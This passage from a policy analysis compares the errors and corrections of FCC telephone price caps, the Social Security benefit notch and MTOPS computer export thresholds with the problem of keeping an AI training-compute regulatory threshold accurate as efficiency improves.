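| Index | Inflation minus a fixed offset | Consumer prices | None; officials chose each new threshold |
| Source of error | A doubtful figure for 1984 | Inflation counted twice | Poor forecasts and long gaps between changes |
| Size | 0.7% a year at first | About 2% a year | Ordinary chips above the military threshold by 1999; later, a threshold above nearly all computers on sale |
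| Time to detection | About four years | Two and a half years | Predicted in 1995, before the threshold took effect |
| Correction | Higher offset; full reset in 1995, partial reset in 1997 | Lower level and slower growth, for later retirees only | Seven increases, then a new unit |
| Main resistance | Local telephone companies | Retirees born from 1917 | Members of Congress concerned about security |

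The telephone and Social Security errors grew far more slowly than an error in a compute threshold would. At 0.7% a year, a telephone cap would take 58 years to be wrong by a factor of 1.5. In the three-versus-two example, a compute threshold is wrong by that factor after its first cut. After four years, about as long as the FCC took to notice its error, the threshold is wrong by a factor of 5.1.

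The export controls are the closest of the three comparisons, because computing speed grew about as fast as AI efficiency does, and also the least encouraging. Officials changed the threshold often but had no reliable way to measure where it should be. They went from controlling ordinary chips to exempting machines that hardly anyone made.

### Prices and benefits are much easier to measure

The FCC and Congress had price indexes, payroll records and audited company accounts. Even so, the FCC's estimates of the right offset for individual years between 1986 and 1995 ranged from −0.5% to 8.8%. They averaged 5.2%, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Using that average for five years would leave a cap up to about 8% too high or too low, at 95% confidence. For AI, the narrowest published interval gives a 210-fold range over five years. Neither figure includes future yearly shocks.

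The lowest and highest estimates of the offset that companies submitted to the FCC in its first review, 2.3% and 5.9%, would have produced caps only about 20% apart after five years. Yet the choice of an offset kept the FCC in court for much of a decade, partly because each tenth of a percentage point was worth $23 million in charges. An American agency that had to defend a value of g could expect similar lawsuits and would have much weaker data to support its choice. If it raised g because of a few fast years, it would also have to explain why it expected that pace to continue, which the FCC failed to do.

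The agencies also had warning signs that didn't depend on the index. The FCC could see from high profits that its offset was too low, and Congress could see from a growing deficit that the benefit formula had a problem. AI regulators have no equivalent accounts to check. If a compute threshold is too low, developers will complain about the paperwork, much as computer makers asked for higher export thresholds, whereas developers who escape the rule because the threshold is too high have no reason to say so. Political pressure may therefore correct a threshold that is too low sooner than one that is too high, even where the high one does more harm.

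### Lessons for resetting a compute threshold

The FCC's 1995 reset survived in court partly because the agency had announced the review before companies made their choices. A law that cuts a compute threshold every year could state from the start that regulators may reset the level as well as the annual factor. Other courts might not reason the same way, but developers would find it harder to claim that a reset had surprised them.

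The FCC's reason for stopping at a one-year reset in 1997 applies less to compute thresholds. Price caps were meant to reward companies for becoming more efficient, and a full reset would have taken away part of that reward. A compute threshold isn't meant to reward efficient training, so regulators have less reason to leave an old error in place, though developers would still want reasonably stable rules.

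The notch shows how exempting people from a correction can create a new grievance. If regulators lower a threshold but permanently exempt existing models, two developers with equally capable models could have different duties because one finished training a month earlier. The Ford administration's approach suggests a compromise that protects what someone already has without letting it grow under the old rule. An existing model could stay exempt until its developer trained it further, much as in MIRI's draft treaty.

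The history of MTOPS also suggests that regulators should review the unit of measurement as well as the threshold. Officials raised the export threshold twice more after experts had told GAO that the measure no longer worked. Training compute has a similar weakness because it leaves out inference, and changing the annual factor would not fix that.
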